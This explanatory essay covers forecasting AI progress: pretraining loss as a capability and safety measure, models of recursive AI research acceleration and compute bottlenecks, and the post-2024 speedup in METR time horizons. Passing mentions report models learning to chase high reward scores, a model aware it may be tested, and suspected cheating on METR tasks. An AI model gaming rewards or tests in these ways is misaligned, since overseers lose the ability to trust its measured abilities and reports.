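In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use loss to compare models and to agree on safety standards. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training.

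The first two columns below follow overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third converts the loss into the typical probability a model gives to the next token (a word or word fragment).

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
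| About 0.76 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative capabilities expected | 50–51% |

The remaining distance is about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though it looks small. Small gains also multiply over a long text, much as they do over a long task. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 makes the actual next 100 tokens about 1,100 times as probable under the model, since e^(0.07 × 100) is about 1,100. A modest change in loss could therefore plausibly matter a great deal. But the average loss does not show where the improvement is. The model might be slightly better at every token, or much better at the one token in a hundred that determines whether a program works.

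Pachocki's forecast specifies a range of loss and a test text, so OpenAI can tell when a model reaches that range. It doesn't specify which capabilities will appear, how anyone would recognise them as transformative, or how much later training they might require. AI could do remarkable new things in mathematics or programming without transforming the world. If the next model with a loss below 0.70 produces one impressive result, supporters can count the forecast as correct, and it's hard to say what result would count against it.

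The forecast has no date either. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated a 2026 pace of 0.156 a year. OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after November at that pace, but it would take almost a year and a half at the pace of earlier years, which was one seventh as fast. A scaling law could help choose between these dates if OpenAI published how much computing power each model had used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, was fascinated by how well loss still tracks real-world performance, and wanted to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates.

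Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The objection is fair to the extent that people linked 0.76 to mathematics by looking at a model that had already produced the results. People had made the same complaint about GPT-3. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a comment thread about Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano, one reader thought GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of ordinary progress. Another replied that its impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text.

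The chart may also contain errors. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that its shape was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but did not rule it out, since OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. That would raise a loss of 0.91 to 1.01, an increase larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Unless the chart corrects for this, it could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

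### The same loss with different abilities

Kaplan answered Pachocki two weeks later by publishing Anthropic's own losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He had three reservations about using it to limit AI development. The first, which is also a problem for forecasters, is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), the later training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions.

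OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example. Their losses are almost the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The table gives 机器之心's figures for these and other models. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

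| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

By Epoch AI's rough conversion, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o corresponds to a time horizon about 20 times as long. A forecast based on loss alone would have predicted no change between the two models. It would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly differed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before they answer.

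Ability can therefore speed up while loss does not change, and the opposite may have happened in 2026. METR suggested in December that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which could explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend when the ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. The hypothesis fits how the two measures work, since loss tests one token at a time, whereas a benchmark often tests whether a model can produce a long, coherent answer.

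In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a November 2026 post on LessWrong, Ivanov estimated how much of AI progress is not reflected in loss. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts ECI scores from loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This percentage hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code.

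On these figures, loss is clearly informative about ability, but the ability that goes with a given loss changes over time. Two models with a loss of 0.70, released two years apart, would differ by about 14 points if the trend held and also applied to OpenAI's models. Pachocki's window might then bring more abilities in 2028 than in 2027, and the abilities he expects there might appear at a higher loss if RL improves quickly enough. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' private models.

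Kaplan's second reservation is that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. They could change how training ends or add another training objective, and customers would not notice because they pay for the finished model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite loss on any text containing that letter but may still be extremely capable. By contrast, a company could lower its score on a broad set of benchmarks only by selling a worse product or lying about it. The relation between loss and ability might therefore stop holding once somebody regulated loss, much as Lucas argued about the Phillips curve.

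The third reservation is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models trained with much more RL. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a mistake in the RL reward can teach a model to chase high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan regarded this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it might be in a test. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including its benchmark scores and how much it speeds up AI research.

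## What happens to the trend when AI does AI research

Human researchers, with more computing power every year, produced most of the progress behind the trends described so far. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Some observers see this as the start of the intelligence explosion that Good described. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, others think AI research tools are more like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

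The trend depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but research gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made.

### Ten doublings in three years or twelve

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a company whose chips never change. The chips run one AI, which writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers take two months and double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes four, twice as many as the first doubling, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same.

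The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let A be software efficiency and R all the research anyone has done so far. The simplest model assumes that

A ∝ R^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the chips now run twice as many AIs. The length of each doubling is therefore the length of the last one multiplied by

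2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace when they wrote.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.3 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 28.5 months |
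| All ten | 38 months | 60 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. All three curves are smooth, yet this progress takes just over three years at r = 1.2 and more than twelve at r = 0.8. The second doubling is only about three weeks shorter than the first at r = 1.2, and about five weeks longer at r = 0.8. Few measures of software efficiency are precise enough to detect such small differences.

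At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. In Christiano's series of 12, 6 and 3 months, each doubling takes half as long as the last. That would require r to be infinite, which means that research never gets harder.

Progress can also be fast without speeding up. Eth and Davidson expect automation to add so many AI researchers that the first doubling of efficiency afterwards might take only a month. If r were 0.7, each doubling would then take 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would still grow about 30-fold in the first year. If r were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and all of them together would take less than three months.

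As software approached the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, r would fall towards zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human level. But nobody knows where it is, so the model can't be used to predict when an explosion would end.

### How researchers estimate r

To estimate r, researchers compare how quickly software has improved with how quickly the effort behind it has grown. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its Elo rating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measures effort by the number of tests the developers ran, and estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

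Even this estimate is far too imprecise for a forecast. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about three and a half years with r two standard errors above the estimate, and more than 200 years with r two standard errors below it.

For other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers.

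| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25–0.32 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 |

The estimate for computer vision has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It concerns the compute needed to train a system, while the estimate for reinforcement learning concerns the data a system needs. Neither measures how many AIs a given set of chips can run, which the simplest model requires.

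Eth and Davidson rely largely on the same estimates, but they raise r by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps by another factor of two for gains in ability that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. Ten doublings would take 60 months at r = 1 and 15 months at r = 4. Progress speeds up across almost all of that range, but the range is that high partly because of the two adjustments, for which they had much less data.

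Two later estimates use figures from AI companies. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, combine the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget after ChatGPT's release with estimates of how quickly training efficiency was improving. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that training efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments all triple every year, which makes r exactly 1.

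This result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, which differ partly because they cover different stages and scales of training. If research effort triples every year, those rates imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, or from a few inventions that help more as training runs get larger. AIs with a fixed supply of chips and no new source of data might not repeat either kind of progress.

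Ho and Whitfill say r could be higher than these estimates because AI companies use ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly. Including that effort would reduce the measured growth in research effort and so raise the estimate of r. They conclude that controlled experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same figures.

### How much research a better model adds

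In the simplest model, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. But a company may use the added efficiency to train a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one, and nobody knows exactly how much research the better model adds. If a 1% increase in efficiency raises research effort by s%, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, and AI can keep speeding up its own progress only if r × s is greater than 1.

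To calculate s, Cunningham and colleagues start with Epoch AI's data, in which doubling the effective computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. If r is 1, each ECI point would need to raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain its own acceleration.

They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If the same gain applied to research as a whole, productivity would have risen 9% per ECI point, which implies an s of about 0.56. Without more people or chips, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 35% longer than the last.

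The fourfold figure is probably too high, since staff estimated it themselves and labour is only one part of research. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. These problems suggest that even 9% is too high. However, 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was growing. If each point added 3% at the start and 15% at the end, the average would still be 9%, but the loop would already have reached the threshold.

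In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note accompanying the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) described the calibration as very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also avoided using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some writers apply it whenever AI helps to improve AI, and others only when AI needs no human help at all, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun.

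### When chips become the bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that chips account for about two thirds of the value of research inputs and labour for one third. Under Cobb–Douglas, a standard economic formula, doubling the labour without adding chips raises research effort by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26. This makes s one third, so r would have to be above 3 for progress to keep speeding up. If r were 1.2, ten doublings would take 37 years instead of 38 months.

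Kwa (2026) guesses in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research and development. That gives labour a weight of about 55% in the Cobb–Douglas formula, instead of a third.

Many economists expect a harder limit. Their usual formula for combining labour L with computing power K is

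speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with both inputs set to 1 at the start. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, and there is no limit to how fast research can go. When ρ is negative, progress cannot go faster than 2^(−1/ρ) times its original speed, however much labour a company adds. The table shows the speed of progress when the amount of computing power stays the same.

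| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

This kind of bottleneck would appear late. With ten times the labour, even the extreme cases differ by less than a factor of two, but with a thousand times the labour they differ by a factor of 16. AI could therefore speed up research for some time, as an explosion would require, before progress levelled off. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early acceleration would greatly overestimate later progress.

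*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) cites economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's. Epoch AI had illustrated the problem with a study of American manufacturing that gave a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson thinks this estimate greatly overstates the bottleneck for AI research. Such studies usually cover cases where the labour-to-capital ratio changes by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

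In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Their median answer was six times. At ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress that much. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they show how low a limit ρ = −0.4 puts on the speedup.

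Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so s is 1 again and the bottleneck disappears. However, this works only if the experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those keep growing, better software may not let them run more experiments.

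A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* raised another objection to the formula. Computing power for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If neither could replace the other, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and extra chips should have been nearly useless. Davidson agreed that this was a convincing argument against treating all computing power alike. But he guessed that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models had hardly grown, so these experiments could still be a bottleneck.

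The available data do not settle whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing power appeared easy to replace with labour when they counted all of it used for research, but the two appeared to depend on each other when they counted experiments relative to the size of the leading models. The main disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

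In 2025 Davidson thought that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute bottlenecks would probably not matter much until AI had increased research labour about 100,000-fold. In the table, the results for the two ends of his range already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold, which suggests that bottlenecks could matter sooner. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

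### Other reasons to expect a late slowdown

AI may also be much better at some parts of research than others. Suppose two steps in training each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, so overall efficiency roughly doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the part AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck. In an experiment they describe, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first. Their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour continued to bring improvements.

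Some improvements to training work only with larger training runs. AIs that discovered several years' worth of these would still have to wait for the data centres needed to use them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that had been doubling every six months would double once a year. Shortages of electricity or investment, or local opposition to data centres, could slow the growth of computing power.

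Hardware may not stay fixed, though. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development: by improving software, designing better chips and producing more of them. Better chips could ease the bottleneck on software progress, but they would take longer to help because they have to be manufactured first.

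Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on what happens outside the laboratory. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and adopting them. They expect building and adopting products to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and developers of safety-critical systems have to learn from real use. For example, a self-driving car company cannot quickly gather years of experience on public roads by running more copies of its software.

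This argument is relevant to when AI will transform the world, but it does not show that AI research will slow down. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, a task that computers can check, while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to measure. Software efficiency would then rise rapidly while the economy grew at about the same rate as before.

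### Davidson's three stages

In November 2026 Davidson revised his view after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. A higher ECI score gives a company more AI research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort.
3. More research effort leads to a higher ECI score.

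He changed the first stage the most. The ECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about as much as they would have in two years at the earlier rate, and he had not expected a gain of that size to add so much labour.

He changed his view of the second stage only slightly. Growth in training compute had not accelerated, so the faster progress counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps without extra chips. It does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace, because the formula for labour and computing power allows speed to double even when ρ is just above −1. In an earlier version of his post, published six days before, Davidson had claimed that the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists.

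On the third stage, METR thought factors other than AI assistance had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Davidson took this as a sign that research had become somewhat more productive. He added that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration should revise their view of this stage more, unless hiring or computing power for experiments had also sped up. Doubting the first stage therefore doesn't remove the evidence for a stronger loop.

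Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion had become more likely but was far from certain. He was more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, which would make progress much faster even if it did not keep accelerating.

### Forecasting models built on the loop

Davidson used a larger model, which he built in 2023, to estimate that about three years would separate AI that can do 20% of human jobs from AI that can do all of them. The model starts with the computing power needed to train AI at each level, then simulates how spending grows and how chips and software improve as AI takes over more of the economy and more of the research. If the second level needs 10,000 times as much effective computing power as the first, the transition takes four years when effective computing power grows tenfold a year and two years when it grows a hundredfold.

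The AI Futures model starts from METR's time horizon. It first estimates when AI will be able to automate coding, and when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing which experiments to run, an ability called research taste. It then simulates how quickly AI improves itself towards superintelligence, given the computing power available for experiments.

The model's first forecast depends heavily on how much the growth of the time horizon speeds up. Going from 5 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 8.6 doublings. Early in 2026, one of the model's builders put the current doubling time at 5.5 months. At that pace, the increase would take almost four years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it would take less than three. The second forecast depends more on how quickly research taste improves as software does, and how quickly new ideas become harder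 to find.

In early 2026, the same builder estimated that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1. AI Futures has since updated its forecasts, and Davidson said in November that the group seemed more confident than he was that progress would keep accelerating after automation. Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the model to eight parameters in February 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, his version predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

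| Model | Main inputs | Main output | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Computing power needed for 20% and full automation; growth of spending, chips and software | Dates of both levels and the time between them | The two computing-power requirements |
| AI Futures | Time horizon, computing power for experiments, research taste | Dates of automated coding, automated research and superintelligence | Whether horizon doublings get shorter; how fast research taste improves |
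| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | r, ECI gain from better software, extra research per ECI point | Whether AI can keep speeding up its own progress, without a date | Extra research per ECI point |

None of these models can show whether the final period will be smooth, because their smooth curves follow from their assumptions. They assume that AI takes over research gradually, and they use equations whose results change gradually. They don't include a sudden new method of the kind Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect.

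## The faster trend in public measures since 2024

Models of the feedback loop predict a trend break once AI does much of the research. An earlier break had other causes and began in about 2024, when AI was still doing little to speed up research. The best-known public measures of AI capability started rising roughly twice as fast as before. Forecasters can see from this case what a change of slope looks like as it happens and how long people take to recognise it.

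### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizon in March 2025, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added that growth might have sped up in 2024, with the horizon doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, points out that this suggestion was based on only six models.

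By August 2025 the faster trend was easier to see. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times for the time horizon of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had earlier found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning (RL), which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

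METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The last column of the table below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 5 hours 20 minutes, METR's new figure for Claude Opus 4.5, to a working month of 167 hours.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Time to a working month |
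|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 14 months |

A forecaster's choice of starting year therefore changes the answer by more than a factor of two. The choice of tasks also matters. On the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes make the trend line steeper, even if no company has released a new model. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

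METR published a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the fit since 2024. Of the 14 models it re-estimated, 11 were the best available when they came out. The fit since 2024 has even fewer points because it leaves out the 2023 versions of GPT-4.

The newest figure comes from METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This is longer than January's estimate of 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks again, so the difference is poor evidence of a slowdown. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

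### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A bent line always fits old data at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit does not prove that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compared curves by how well they predicted the performance of later models. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning programming tasks.

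Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early models only, calculated the error on models released in the following six months, then added one more model to the early group and repeated. It also checked whether removing a single model changed which curve did best, and whether more frequent releases made progress look faster than it was.

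On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen gradually predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

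Epoch AI also knew which models belonged on which line when it drew the two lines. No forecaster had this information in early 2024, when companies had not yet released enough reasoning models to draw a line through them.

The step may explain why the faster trend seems to start before the first reasoning model. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had earlier placed the start of the trend in early 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until September. Suppose an index rises 8 points a year, and reasoning models then start 4 points higher and gain 16 points a year. If an analyst extends both lines, they cross 4/(16 − 8), or half a year, before the first reasoning model. The step in this example equals only six months of earlier progress, far less than the many years that would make it a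 jump. It is also possible that progress had already sped up before September for some other reason.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies have not focused their RL on the benchmark's conditions, which give a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The benchmark also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break in the trend. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily use RL. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

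The shape of each trend also depends on its scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. The mathematics index has the same weakness as the ECI, because Epoch AI built it in much the same way.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Within a few months, companies used more computing power on each answer, relied more on RL and released models that reason in writing. Epoch AI's test cannot separate the effects of these changes, even though they have different implications for the years that follow.

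**RL catching up with pretraining.** RL used to take a small share of training compute, so companies could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Suppose RL starts at 2% of the total and grows 15-fold a year while the total triples. Its share reaches 10% after one year and 50% after two, and from then on it cannot grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow for this reason in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by 2027. If horizons had doubled every 3.5 months for two years before the slowdown, they would remain about ten times as long as on the old trend.

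A commenter on that post thought the slowdown was already visible in METR's 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. On that chart, progress seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise steeply until o3 and then return to its old slope. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons had become large, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 to 14 hours on the first and about one hour on the second. In METR's formula, which uses the natural logarithm of the odds of success and the base-2 logarithm of task length, the 50% horizon is 2^(1.39/β) times the 80% horizon. A smaller β means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer, and a fall in β from 0.6 to 0.4 would raise the ratio from 5 to 11. Other commenters suspected noise in the 50% figure.

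**More spending per task.** A model can often solve a harder problem if its operator pays for it to work longer. Toby Ord has argued that this spending drove most of the recent gains. If so, progress should slow once companies no longer want to spend more on each task, for example because a person would cost less. A test with a fixed budget should also show little acceleration. WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts, comes close to such a test and shows no acceleration, but a lack of suitable RL would produce the same result.

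Companies may have found a method that will keep improving models at the new pace. Time horizons would then keep growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that at that rate they would reach about six months of human work in early 2028.

**The faster trend may be an artefact of the tests.** Around the time of the break, models' horizons crossed the range from about 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-4's last version of 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 3.8 months. If the easy range explained this speed, growth should have slowed afterwards, but the horizon doubled every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months later. This comparison is inconclusive, because the uncertainty about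 Opus 4.5 alone allows a doubling time anywhere from 2.5 to 6 months. But the ECI also sped up, and it does not use METR's conversion from human time to difficulty.

Evidence since then favours a lasting faster rate over an early slowdown. The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that was already part of the faster trend. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026.

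The RL explanation could still be right about RL's contribution, because improvements in pretraining or AI assistance could hide a slowdown in gains from RL. A narrower version of the artefact explanation is also still possible, in which progress is real and fast on work that a computer can check but slower elsewhere. Naam found slower growth in OpenAI's internal task horizon, which is some evidence for this version.

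### Tests that models outgrow

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had few left by early 2026. The longest took a person about 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

In March, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at the current pace.

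A single task can change such an estimate a lot. Suppose a model completes five of the ten tasks nearest its horizon, and then six on another attempt. With β at 0.5 in METR's formula, its estimated horizon becomes about 75% longer, equal to almost three months of progress.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At the time, the page had no time horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, because the model attempts every task six times and people review suspected cheating. The public data therefore lack some of the models that would show most clearly whether the trend is changing.

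Longer tasks can restore the measure for a while, but they are expensive. If three professionals attempt each of 100 one-hour tasks, METR has to pay for 300 hours of work. The same number of attempts at 40-hour tasks takes 12,000 hours, or about six working years. Each time the horizon doubles, testing the next generation equally well costs twice as much.

Besides longer tasks, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that a computer cannot grade. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This kind of judgement matters in AI research, for example when choosing what to study next. But these are early measurements, and forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from them until METR has tested several generations of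 models in the same way.

### Measures without a maximum score

Revenue has no fixed maximum, and it reflects tasks that customers choose. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. At the early 2026 pace, it would grow eightfold that year.

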